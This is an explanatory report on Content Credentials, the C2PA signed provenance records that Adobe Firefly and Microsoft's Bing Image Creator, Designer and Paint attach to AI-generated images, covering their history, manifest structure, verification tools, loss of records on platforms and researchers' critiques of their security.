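# Default Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly and Microsoft's image generators

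## What Content Credentials are and why Adobe and Microsoft made them the default

A Content Credential is a signed record of what made a media file and how it has been edited since. In 2023 Adobe began attaching one automatically to every image from its AI generator, Firefly. Microsoft did the same that year for Bing Image Creator and later for its design app, Designer. Anyone who opens one of these images in a checking tool can find out that AI made it and which company's software was used.

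The record follows an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), so one company's software can read what another's wrote. Microsoft founded the coalition in 2021 with Adobe, the chip companies Arm and Intel, the BBC and the photo-verification firm Truepic, according to its paper on safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The coalition joined two earlier efforts, Project Origin, which Microsoft had co-founded, and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe had co-founded in 2019. The CAI carried on as a separate body. According to its April 2023 post *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, C2PA writes the specification, and the CAI brings together the companies, newsrooms and camera makers that are meant to use it. The CAI also develops free software for using the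 specification.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

A credential is a kind of metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. Ordinary metadata proves little because anyone with the right editor can rewrite it, so C2PA adds a cryptographic signature. The software that makes the picture puts statements about the file in a block of data called a manifest, binds that block to the picture and signs it. A checking tool can later show who signed it and whether anything has changed since. In *Together*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz (2024), compares this to a wax seal on the back of an envelope. In May 2023, just after Google and the image generator Midjourney announced their own metadata for AI images, IPTC (2023), the press body that maintains standards for photo metadata, noted that Microsoft's plan went further because readers could verify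 who had added the information and when.

Microsoft's *Content Credentials*, a help page for developers, accurately describes the protection as "tamper-evident". If someone changes the picture or the record without signing again, the check fails. But they can also delete the whole record, and then the picture looks like any other. Microsoft (2024) therefore overstated the protection when it told users of its search chatbot that the information "cannot be altered".

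An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that people cannot see but a detector can find. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so a watermark can survive it, as Horvitz notes. The watermark may carry only an identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Someone can also defeat it by repeatedly altering the image until the detector no longer finds the mark.

Fingerprinting software computes a code from how a picture looks, without adding anything to the file, and searches a database for a matching record. This works only if someone has stored one. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media, Adobe says it does this for Firefly. It keeps the provenance data, but not the image, in a cloud service, so viewers can look up the data if the file has lost it. Adobe planned to add a watermark in the next version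 of Firefly's image generator and argued that the "triad" of embedded provenance data, watermarking and fingerprinting works far better than any one technique.

Content Credentials record a file's provenance, meaning its origin and editing history, but they don't establish whether a picture is true. A genuine news photograph with a false caption could pass every check, while a Firefly drawing of the water cycle can be accurate. The word "authenticity" in the names of both C2PA and the CAI can mislead, because the signature can only show who vouched for the file and whether it has changed since. Adobe describes its aim for Firefly more carefully, as giving viewers context and letting them decide whether to trust what they see.

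### From March to December 2023

Adobe announced Content Credentials in 2021 and offered them in a test version of Photoshop, according to Information Age's *Adobe wants to label AI images with its watermark*. It opened Firefly to the public as a beta on 21 March 2023. The launch release mentioned labelling only briefly, saying that AI-generated content "will be tagged accordingly" (Adobe, 2023). A month later, the Content Authenticity Initiative reported that every Firefly asset carried a credential naming the model and its version. A presenter had already demonstrated the feature in the beta at Adobe's launch event, so credentials were very probably included from the first day.

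Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator on the same date, using a version of OpenAI's image model DALL-E. Microsoft's *Create images with your words* describes filters against harmful prompts and a small Bing icon in the bottom left corner of each picture to help show where it came from, but it doesn't mention a credential. The icon is visible, but anyone can crop it off, and it doesn't record the picture's date or history.

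In April C2PA released version 1.3 of its specification, which gave software a standard way to record the use of generative AI. On 10 May Adobe (2023) announced that Firefly would generate images inside Bard, Google's chatbot, in the coming months, and that every image made that way would carry a credential because Firefly had credentials "on by default". Adobe likened the credentials to a nutrition label. Users had generated more than 70 million images in the first month of Firefly's beta.

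Microsoft announced its own plan on 23 May at Build, its developer conference. Neowin's *Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator will soon tag images and videos* (2023) quotes the company as promising to "mark and sign AI-generated content with metadata about its origin" in both products. The feature was due within months. On 21 September, Microsoft (2023) said it was adding credentials to all AI-generated images in Bing, and that Paint and Designer would get them too. About a week later, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* listed the feature as shipped and said that all images from Image Creator now carried a record of the time and date they were created and the fact that AI generated them.

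In October, six months after the launch, Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* reported that people had made over a billion images with Image Creator. Most of those images must have been made before Microsoft began signing them.

Designer's adoption of Content Credentials is harder to date. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images* described it as still planned in October, and late that month Microsoft named only Image Creator as disclosing AI content automatically. An undated Microsoft FAQ for the Designer app says that images users generate or edit there carry credentials. The FAQ is probably no older than 6 November, because it treats DALL-E 3 as part of the app, and Neowin's *Microsoft Designer adds DALL-E 3 support, along with brand kit creation* (2023) reports that the model reached Designer that day.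 The best evidence is a retrospective statement in Microsoft's *Watermarks in preview in Azure OpenAI Service* (2024) that "by the end of 2023" the company was automatically attaching provenance metadata to DALL-E 3 images in Designer, Paint and Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for developers.

That suggests a start in roughly the last two months of 2023. Microsoft does not seem to have published a dated announcement. Its February 2024 references to credentials in "Designer" are ambiguous evidence, because by then Microsoft had also given that name to the former Bing Image Creator.

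### Microsoft's "invisible watermark"

In September, Microsoft called the credential an "invisible, digital watermark", and it used nearly the same phrase in October and the following February. The phrase is confusing because most readers would take it to mean a mark in the pixels and would expect it to survive a screenshot.

The company's other documents show that it meant signed metadata. In the October safety paper, Microsoft treats watermarking and metadata-based provenance as different approaches, explains C2PA as a manifest embedded in the file, and mentions fingerprinting as a possible extra layer that it was still exploring. Microsoft's *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024), published on 13 February, is stronger evidence. It describes provenance technology as already in use in the image tools in Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, while the company was still "actively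 exploring watermarking and fingerprinting techniques". Microsoft would be unlikely to describe watermarking this way if every Bing image had carried a watermark since September. When Microsoft added a pixel watermark to DALL-E 3 images in Azure OpenAI later in 2024, it presented the watermark as an addition to the metadata it had been attaching since 2023.

So the 2023 credential was only signed metadata, with no hidden mark in the pixels. The phrase probably arose because users cannot see metadata in a picture. In a later feature article, Microsoft states that "the metadata is invisible" and offers a checking tool and a browser extension for reading it.

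### The companies' reasons

Adobe explained its reasons in the case study it wrote for the Partnership on AI, whose framework it had endorsed. Although this is the company's own account, it is the fullest explanation that either company has given.

Adobe's first reason is trust. It argues that people who use AI honestly need a way to show it, and that the same technology can help photographers show that a picture came from a camera. Its second reason is to prevent harm, since a realistic image of an event that never happened can mislead people about politics or the news. The third is to protect reputations. Adobe's corporate customers had told it they feared fake reviews, coordinated disinformation and advertisements appearing next to fabricated news, and the advertising group Publicis had joined the CAI for similar reasons. Adobe also had a commercial interest, because it was selling Firefly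 to businesses as safe for commercial use, and a business that worries about fakes can use a way to mark its own material as genuine.

Creators' rights are the fourth reason, and they explain the default least well. Adobe's main example is a "Do Not Train" tag, which artists can add to the credentials of their own work to ask AI developers not to train on it. The tag uses the same technology but gives no reason to label Firefly's output, and Adobe concedes that it concerns how models are made more than the disclosure of what they produce. Attribution is a more relevant argument, because credentials let artists who work with Firefly keep their names attached to the result.

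The decision was also easier for Adobe than it would have been for most companies. Adobe had worked on provenance tools since 2019. In 2022, a year before Firefly appeared, it began automatically attaching a credential to every image that customers downloaded from Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures, to show that the licence came from Adobe. Adobe says its leadership and product teams quickly agreed to extend the practice to Firefly. They foresaw one obstacle, which was that few people outside the company had heard of Content Credentials or would accept them.

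Microsoft has written less about its motives. In February 2024 it called provenance and watermarking essential for combating deepfakes and listed abuses including election deception, financial fraud, nonconsensual pornography and bullying. Politics also played a part. In October 2023 Microsoft presented the signing of Image Creator's pictures as progress on a voluntary commitment it had made to the White House that July. Microsoft had announced the plan two months before making that commitment, so the commitment could not have prompted it, but it may have helped keep the work on schedule.

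### What a default changes

If Adobe and Microsoft had made credentials a setting that users had to switch on, mostly people with a reason to be open about using AI would have done so. Someone who wanted to pass off a generated picture as a photograph would have left the setting off, and so would the much larger number of people who never look at settings. Because the companies attach credentials automatically, users get them without doing anything, and anyone who wants to deceive others has to remove them.

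Content Credentials are not hard to remove, as Adobe acknowledges. Its terms forbid users to remove or alter them, and it can act against the accounts of users who do, but only if it finds out. Attaching them by default is therefore likely to help most with images that nobody meant to misuse, such as a generated image that someone posts as a joke and a stranger later wonders about.

"Default" may be too weak a word, since it suggests a setting that users can change. The companies' 2023 announcements cover every Firefly asset and all Bing images, and mention no way to turn the credentials off. According to a current Microsoft help page, Microsoft 365 users can choose whether to turn on a watermark for AI-generated content, but the software writes information about the use of AI into the metadata of images, video and audio either way.

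The default also introduced people to the technology. Adobe found that many people first encountered a Content Credential when they downloaded a picture from Firefly and saw a notice that it had one. The default also produced credentials in bulk, and Firefly's output was nearing six billion assets by the time of the case study. Adobe's larger hope depends on that kind of volume, because it defines success as ubiquity, with credentials so common that a missing one is a reason to examine a picture more closely. A default in two companies' products could not achieve that alone. At the end of 2023, a picture without a credential might have come from an ordinary camera, another company's generator, Bing before September, or Firefly by way of a website that had removed the record.

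## How generating and editing an image are recorded

A Firefly user types a prompt, gets a picture and downloads it. Adobe attaches the Content Credential at the download.

### From prompt to downloaded file

C2PA calls the statements in a manifest assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every manifest. One is a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the manifest to the picture with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte code for a picture of any size.

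The manifest contains a hash of the file but normally sits inside that file, so adding it would change the hash. To avoid this, the software leaves the section holding the manifest out of the hash and records where that section begins and how long it is. In a test image from the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Manifest examples*, the excluded section is 51,179 bytes long, and a thumbnail of the picture takes up about three-fifths of it.

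The software then computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in another block, the claim. It signs only the claim, using the company's private key. A certificate in the file gives the signer's name and the public key for checking the signature.

Signing the claim protects everything else. If someone repaints a corner of the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If they replace that hash as well, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If they then change the claim to match, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one in Adobe's name without Adobe's key.

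Finally, the software packs the assertions, claim and signature into the manifest and embeds it in the file. It can also request a time stamp from an outside service to confirm when the manifest existed. According to C2PA, a manifest without a time stamp becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires, but anyone who adds a time stamp before then can keep it valid for longer.

### What the signature proves

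A valid signature shows who made the statements in a record, but not that they are true, so the record's reliability depends on who signed it and what they could know. Adobe runs the software that makes a Firefly image and has little reason to say that AI made a picture when it didn't, so a valid Firefly record is strong evidence of AI generation. The same statement from an unknown signer would be weaker evidence.

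C2PA tries to distinguish known signers from unknown ones with a list of organisations it trusts to issue certificates. It introduced the list in version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, after the first Firefly and Bing records were made. C2PA now manages the list through a public programme that also assesses whether products follow the specification and keep their signing keys secure.

A trusted signer may not vouch for everything in a manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, distinguishes "created" assertions, which the signer makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which come from somewhere else. For example, a location that an editing app copies from a photo's older metadata is a gathered assertion. The signature protects it from later tampering, but the signer doesn't claim that the location is right. The CAI's free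 software treats every assertion except the hash of the picture as gathered unless the developer changes the settings. A careless developer could sign a statement that AI made an image without formally vouching for it.

### The fields Adobe and Microsoft list

Adobe lists what it always includes in the automatic records for Firefly images. Microsoft has a shorter list of "key" fields for Azure OpenAI.

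| Information | Adobe Firefly | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Adobe Inc. | Microsoft Corporation, as a checking tool displays it |
| Date | When Adobe issued the credential | "when": the time the software created the credential |
| Software | The app or device, and separately the AI tool | "softwareAgent": "Azure OpenAI DALL-E" or "Azure OpenAI ImageGen" |
| What happened | Actions: only "Created" or "Other edits" | "description": "AI Generated Image" |
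| Thumbnail | Only for Text to image on the Firefly website | Not in the list |

Both dates refer to the credential, not the picture. Adobe attaches the credential at download, so an image generated on Monday and downloaded on Friday would presumably carry Friday's date.

Adobe's list existed by March 2026, when the company last updated the Chinese version. In August, Adobe began extending automatic records across its products to comply with new laws. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, these records may include the name and version of the AI system, the model, whether AI generated or edited the content, and an identifier for each use of AI. They may also include the time of the generation or edit itself, which would remove the ambiguity about dates.

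Microsoft's list of fields describes Azure. The company does not seem to have published an equivalent for Bing Image Creator or Designer, so the evidence that the list applies to them is indirect. For Bing, that evidence is fairly good. The two facts that Microsoft promised in its 2023 release notes correspond to "when" and "description", and the verifiable signer that IPTC mentioned corresponds to the issuer. In October 2023, Wake Forest University (2023) showed an Image Creator picture with a readable record in the public checking tool. The "softwareAgent" values probably don't carry over, because they contain the name Azure. Microsoft's FAQ for Designer doesn't list the fields.

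### From Adobe's own entry to standard codes

When Firefly launched, C2PA had no standard way yet to record that generative AI had made an image. Boucher, a blogger who pieced together how the feature worked while waiting for access to Firefly, found that Adobe used a custom entry called "com.adobe.generative-ai", which the C2PA standard allows. Other companies' software could check that the entry was unaltered, but could interpret it only if its developers knew what Adobe's label meant.

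A partial solution already existed in the C2PA specification. According to its version history, version 1.2, in October 2022, added a field to actions for the digital source type, a standard code from a list that IPTC maintains for how content was created. Version 1.3, in April 2023, explained how to use an action with one of these codes to indicate generative AI. Google and Midjourney were using the same codes in their unsigned metadata, so a program could look for one code across several companies' images.

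The code for an entirely AI-generated image is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The code for an image that combines AI-generated and other material, such as a photograph with an AI-generated sky, is "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other codes cover camera captures and edits that people make without generative tools.

By June 2024 Photoshop was writing the standard codes. In the Adobe forum thread *Generative AI and Metadata* (2024), a user asked how a file's metadata records Generative Fill, the Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-generated content. Another user, Stephen Marsh, replied with the metadata of a file from Photoshop 25.7. It contained a single action, "edited", with Adobe Firefly as the software and the code for mixed content. The manifest listed only two assertions, the action and the hash of the picture, so a reader could learn that AI had changed the image,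 but not whether the starting point was a photograph or another AI image.

C2PA closed that gap in the next revision. In slides from August that year, C2PA (2024) announced that version 2.1 would require a "created" or "opened" action. C2PA's current guidance requires every standard manifest to record whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) states that in version 2.4, the "created" action for an AI image must include the time, the software and a source type. Developers can add a separate AI disclosure, which must give the type of model and can also include the model's name and the level of human oversight.

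### A worked example

Suppose someone generates a picture of an empty harbour in Firefly, downloads it, and uses Generative Fill in Photoshop to add a sailing boat. The sample below illustrates the record in the final file, based on C2PA's current guidance. It is much shorter than a real record, and the dates and manifest names are invented. Real manifests give each source type as a full web address.

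```json
{
  "active_manifest": "photoshop-edit",
  "manifests": {
    "firefly-original": {
      "c2pa.actions.v2": [
        {
          "action": "c2pa.created",
          "when": "2026-11-02T10:15:00Z",
          "softwareAgent": "Adobe Firefly",
          "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
        }
      ],
      "c2pa.hash.data": "hash of the empty harbour",
      "signature": "Adobe Inc."
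    },
    "photoshop-edit": {
      "c2pa.ingredient.v3": {
        "relationship": "parentOf",
        "activeManifest": "firefly-original"
      },
      "c2pa.actions.v2": [
        {
          "action": "c2pa.opened",
          "ingredient": "c2pa.ingredient.v3"
        },
        {
          "action": "c2pa.edited",
          "when": "2026-11-02T11:40:00Z",
          "softwareAgent": "Adobe Firefly",
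          "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia"
        }
      ],
      "c2pa.hash.data": "hash of the harbour with the boat",
      "signature": "Adobe Inc."
    }
  }
}
```

The file now holds two manifests, Firefly's original and a second one added by Photoshop, which becomes the active manifest. The second manifest lists the Firefly picture as an ingredient and labels it "parentOf", which means that the new picture was made directly from it. The "opened" action points to that ingredient, and the "edited" action records the use of Generative Fill.

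A checking tool can compare the final picture only with the hash in the active manifest. Firefly's hash was made from the harbour without the boat, and that version is no longer in the file. The tool can still verify the signature on the first manifest, but it has to rely on Photoshop for whether the first picture matched its record. Photoshop should have checked this when the user opened the picture, and should have saved the result of that check.

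The two source types also need to be read together. Someone who looked only at the latest edit would see the code for mixed content and might think the harbour was real and only the boat artificial. The first manifest shows that AI generated the harbour too. If a website had stripped that manifest before the user opened the file in Photoshop, Photoshop could have recorded only an ingredient of unknown origin, and the final record would look much like that of a retouched photograph.

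Developers could easily apply the codes differently, as C2PA's own samples show. In one sample, the action of enhancing an existing picture with AI has the code for wholly generated content, while in another, the action of removing a tree from the background with AI has the code for mixed content. A program that applied the code on any single action to the whole image would class the enhanced picture as entirely artificial, even if it began as a photograph.

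Photoshop could also describe the boat more precisely. Since version 1.3, the standard has let software record which part of an image an action changed, and C2PA recommends doing so where possible. In the tree example, the record gives the position and size of a rectangle, which a viewing tool could outline on the picture. Adobe's published lists of fields don't mention this information.

Other ways of making the same picture would leave different records. If the user had generated the boat separately and pasted it in, Photoshop could record a "placed" action and list the boat as a component, along with the boat's own history if it had one. If the user later brightened the picture by hand, a further "edited" action could have the code "humanEdits", and the earlier entries would still show which steps used AI.

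Some Adobe software has to rebuild the record after an edit. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* describes how Journey Optimizer, an app for marketing campaigns, does this. Cropping a picture there creates a new image, which would normally erase the credential, so the app reads the old record first, then rebuilds it and attaches it to the new image. When a user combines several images, the app merges their records into one that lists every source involving generative AI. If no source has such a record, the app doesn't create one.

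### When an Adobe app uses another company's model

As of November 2026, Adobe lets Firefly users choose image models from other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, so an image made in Firefly no longer always comes from Adobe's own model. Generative Fill in Photoshop also works with some Google and Black Forest Labs models. Adobe says Content Credentials may be one of the ways it indicates that one of these "partner models" was used.

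Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*, a help page for an advertising tool, has a current example that lists the AI system as "Adobe Firefly C2PA" and the model as Google's Gemini Flash. Anyone who read only the AI system field would wrongly credit the picture to an Adobe model. The separate model field matters more now than in 2023, when Firefly ran only Adobe's own models.

Under C2PA's guidance, an app that calls an outside AI tool and gets back a picture with no manifest can list the picture as an ingredient and add the source type itself. The reader then relies on the app maker's statement that AI was involved, without a signed statement from the company whose tool produced the picture.

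### What the record leaves out

The prompt is the most obvious omission from both Adobe's list for Firefly and Microsoft's for Azure. The standard does allow software to list a prompt as an "input" ingredient, along with any reference images and settings such as the random seed, a number that helps to reproduce a result. Adobe describes its automatic fields as non-personal and says it adds nothing further unless the user opts in.

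Leaving out the prompt protects users, because prompts can contain names, unreleased products and private matters that anyone who received the picture could otherwise read. C2PA advises developers to get the writer's consent before embedding a prompt. Without the prompt, a viewer can learn that AI made a realistic picture of a flooded street, but not whether the user asked for a real town by name. The automatic record also omits the user's name, so the credential identifies Adobe or Microsoft but not the person who made the image.

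The list of actions is also coarse. "Other edits" could cover anything from a small repair to a new background. The list doesn't reliably show what remains in the picture, either. In the 2024 forum thread, the user who asked about Generative Fill had found in a test that the AI entry stayed in the file even after they deleted the generated material. In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*, ahweber (2026) complained of a similar problem and argued that a file should not count as AI if all its old layers have been deleted and only a plain rectangle added. A volunteer on the forum replied that the software records the use of the tool and doesn't track what happens to the result. These are users' accounts, not Adobe's, but they fit the way the standard works, since an action describes something done to a file and a later deletion doesn't remove that record.

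## How to check an image, and how its record gets lost

Anyone can read a Firefly or Bing record by opening Adobe's Inspect tool in a browser and dragging the file onto the page. If the file has a record, Inspect can show who signed it, which tool made the picture and whether that tool used generative AI. Adobe says Inspect doesn't upload or store the file. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the inspect tool on Adobe Content Authenticity (Beta)*, Inspect reads JPEG, PNG, WebP and most other common image formats, and some video, audio and PDF files. The Content Credentials Verify page is a similar public tool. Adobe also offers an extension for Chrome and related browsers for checking pictures already on a website.

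The best version to check is the earliest one available, ideally the original download, because each copy or re-save can remove the record.

### What the result means

A fully valid result means that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that the picture still matches the hash in its record. In Microsoft's February report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a viewer can then be highly confident that this is the file the signer signed and that nobody has since changed the statements in its record. A valid record from Adobe that names Firefly as the creator is enough to conclude that AI made the picture. A record signed by an app on someone's own computer deserves more caution, because the computer's owner can usually tamper with the software running on it.

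A failed check means that the record can't be relied on to describe the picture in its present form. Someone may have altered the picture to deceive people, or may just have brightened it in a program that doesn't update the record. Sometimes the check fails even though nobody has changed the file. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* includes a genuine CBC news photograph that fails because the broadcaster signed it with an older certificate. A failed check is therefore a reason to look for another copy, but it doesn't prove forgery.

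**If the tool finds no record, that does not show that the image is real.** The viewer has learned almost nothing, because most pictures have no record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page that tracks adoption, counted 15 records among 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) in mid-2026.

In these cases, software can help by judging from the pixels alone whether AI made the picture. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors are right about 95% of the time on images from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets.

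### How records disappear

Taking a screenshot removes a picture's record, and saving the picture again can too if the program or file format doesn't support Content Credentials. Paint avoids part of this problem by letting users save AI-generated images only in formats that keep the record, which are PNG, JPEG, GIF and Paint's own format.

Some social media sites remove metadata from the pictures people post, and the person posting can't control this. A site could still read the record before removing it and show viewers its own label. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work, told the news site Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

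Indicator tested how often viewers see a label. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

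Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Some of these failures began with the generators. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to its AI images. According to IPTC, Meta's tool wrote the standard AI code into ordinary, unsigned metadata, where Instagram recognised it in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload.

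The audits measured labels, so they don't show how often a record stayed in the file after a platform processed it. The second audit also left out Adobe's and Microsoft's generators, so its figures are only a rough guide to what happens to a Firefly or Designer picture. Still, a platform that ignores signed records from Google and OpenAI is unlikely to treat Adobe's much better. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported a similar outcome from a smaller test, in which only one app told users the video wasn't real.

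### What viewers see on LinkedIn

Young and colleagues made an image in Microsoft Designer in February 2026 and posted it on five platforms. LinkedIn automatically added the "Cr" icon, the symbol for Content Credentials, which viewers could select to read where the picture came from. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the person posting had switched on an AI label by hand, so the test doesn't show whether those platforms would have labelled the image unprompted. One picture also can't show how reliably a platform works. But people who mean to deceive can simply leave a manual label off.

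LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also had to decide what to tell viewers, because a full record contains far more technical detail than they want and a short summary can mislead. In the Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, Microsoft reports that its engineers had to work out which details were most helpful, and that subtle changes in wording could change how users understood them. A label such as "AI was used in this image" would be true of a wholly generated harbour or a real harbour with one generated boat, but many readers would take it to mean that the whole scene is artificial.

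Good wording helps only people who notice the label. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, then watched them examine selected media on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments, which were easier to find and more familiar. Participants struggled with inconsistently placed labels and unclear metadata. For blind and low-vision participants, parts of the interface also did not work well with their assistive tools. People could easily overlook a small icon like LinkedIn's too, although the study did not test LinkedIn.

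People seem to respond to provenance information when it is shown to them. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed each participant six previews of news articles, with or without a provenance label. The labels made images seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the news source. This is encouraging for publishers but also carries a risk, because earlier research cited by Ide and colleagues found that people often mistake a trustworthy record of a picture's origin for evidence that the picture is true.

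### Recovering a lost record

If a Firefly image has lost its record but Adobe has kept a copy in its cloud, a user can drop the image into Inspect and choose "Search for possible matches". Adobe says the search looks for a stored record with a similar fingerprint, or for an invisible watermark applied with Adobe's Content Authenticity app.

Recovery can work "even from a screenshot", according to Adobe's *Find and recover matching Content Credentials*. It requires a copy of the record in the cloud, but some Adobe apps only embed the record in the file. If a website strips the record from one of those files, Inspect may be unable to recover it. Adobe had planned to add a watermark to Firefly's output, but its instructions for Inspect mention only watermarks from the Content Authenticity app. For many Firefly images, recovery may therefore depend on the fingerprint alone.

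Companies also use different watermarks, and a tool that reads one may miss another. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a demonstration by Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc, in which a single browser extension detected both companies' marks and fetched the matching records.

Microsoft's report is stricter about what recovering a record can establish. Young and colleagues considered a hypothetical system with all three of Adobe's layers: a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint, with the last two pointing to a stored copy of the record. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might return after various errors and attacks. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them included an exact hash match. In 16, the match was with the record still attached to the file. In the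 other four, the attached record was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored record whose hash did. These counts don't measure how often each combination occurs.

A screenshot usually won't provide an exact match, because it is a new file with different data. The watermark might survive and lead to the right record, but the hash in that record would no longer match. Microsoft classes this as low confidence. A fingerprint match alone ranks even lower, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The recovery that Adobe advertises for screenshots is therefore among the results that Microsoft considers too weak to show the public and would leave to forensic investigators, who can compare the pictures themselves.

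Adobe's approach seems reasonable if the user only wants to know whether a picture began as AI output. The user can compare the screenshot with the stored image, and Inspect labels its results "possible" matches. Microsoft's caution matters more if someone wants to know whether a picture is unaltered, since a picture with a changed face or street sign could still produce a convincing match.

Young and colleagues warn that attackers may want to reverse a signal as well as erase it. An attacker could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, so that a crude tool reports the whole picture as AI-generated. Someone could also sign a generated picture as though it came from a camera. The report recommends that tools show where an edit occurred and what the picture looked like before it, which would expose the trivial edit. False signing is harder to stop, because preventing it depends on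 trusted signers protecting their keys and on checking tools quickly rejecting stolen ones. Young and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three layers.

### Weaknesses in the checking tools

Checking tools can give different results even when an image's record is intact. In the critique *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency tested C2PA's specifications and several checking tools. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

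The researchers' most serious finding concerns certificates that a company has cancelled because someone misused them. C2PA doesn't require tools to check whether a certificate has been cancelled. A photographer had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon cancelled the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect still showed the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither showed users that the certificate had been cancelled. Both tools had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which they say relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine how a product works.

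The date and location displayed for a signed image can also be false. The researchers replaced the time stamp on a signed image, and the Verify page displayed the new date without a warning. C2PA lets signers leave parts of a file's other metadata unprotected, partly so that people can remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location unprotected, so the researchers were able to insert a false one, and a checking tool displayed it.

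An image's record can also start failing checks as it ages. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Inspect and Verify, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This is a serious weakness because the record is meant to help strangers understand old pictures.

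The paper's broadest claim, that C2PA achieves none of its own security goals, needs some qualification. According to a notice for a talk by Golaszewski at UMBC, the university where he teaches, C2PA does make tampering with its statements evident, but this isn't enough to verify where a picture came from. Both claims can be true if the cryptography works but fails to protect anyone once a tool accepts a stolen key.

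Forgery is less of a danger for Firefly and Bing images than for photographs, because few people have a reason to forge a record that marks an image as AI-generated. They have more reason to forge a camera record, which can make a fake look real. But expired certificates and tools that give contradictory results can affect any signed image.

C2PA does not seem to have published a reply. Version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, as did the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released the same month as the paper, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues, writing for one of C2PA's founders, are more hopeful about the conformance programme. They point out that, since version 2.3, it has assigned security levels to signing certificates, so a tool could tell a well-protected signer from a weak one. They concede that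 there is no guidance yet on how to show those levels to viewers.

### The hidden identifier in Paint and Photos

The identifier that lets a watermark lead to a lost record can also make the picture traceable.

In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (August 2026), the software engineer Xusheng Li examined the two apps' code, traced what happens when a user generates a picture, and showed that both apps already embed such an identifier. Some newer Windows computers, which Microsoft calls Copilot+ PCs, can generate the image on the device, but Paint first sends the prompt to Microsoft for moderation. The server returns a moderated prompt and a 16-byte identifier, and Paint hides the identifier in the pixels of the finished picture.

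Paint also has a setting for a visible watermark, a small Copilot logo in the corner. Turning it off doesn't affect the hidden watermark. If Paint can't embed the identifier, it reports an error and withholds the picture, but Photos appears to deliver the picture anyway, according to CyberInsider.

The same identifier appears in the picture's Content Credential. In one example, the record listed the watermarking method as "invismark", also the name of a method that Microsoft researchers published two years earlier. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported in *InvisMark* that their detector recovered more than 97% of the hidden bits after various alterations to the image. That figure may not apply to Paint, because the apps may use a different version under the same name. The published method uses neural networks, while Li describes an encoder that spreads the message over blocks of the image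 and places each bit at least three times.

Li's analysis shows that Microsoft issues the identifier, that it is stored in two places in the picture, and that users can't turn it off in the settings. Each generation appears to get a new identifier, so two pictures by the same person would not share one. An outsider who extracted it would get only a string of characters.

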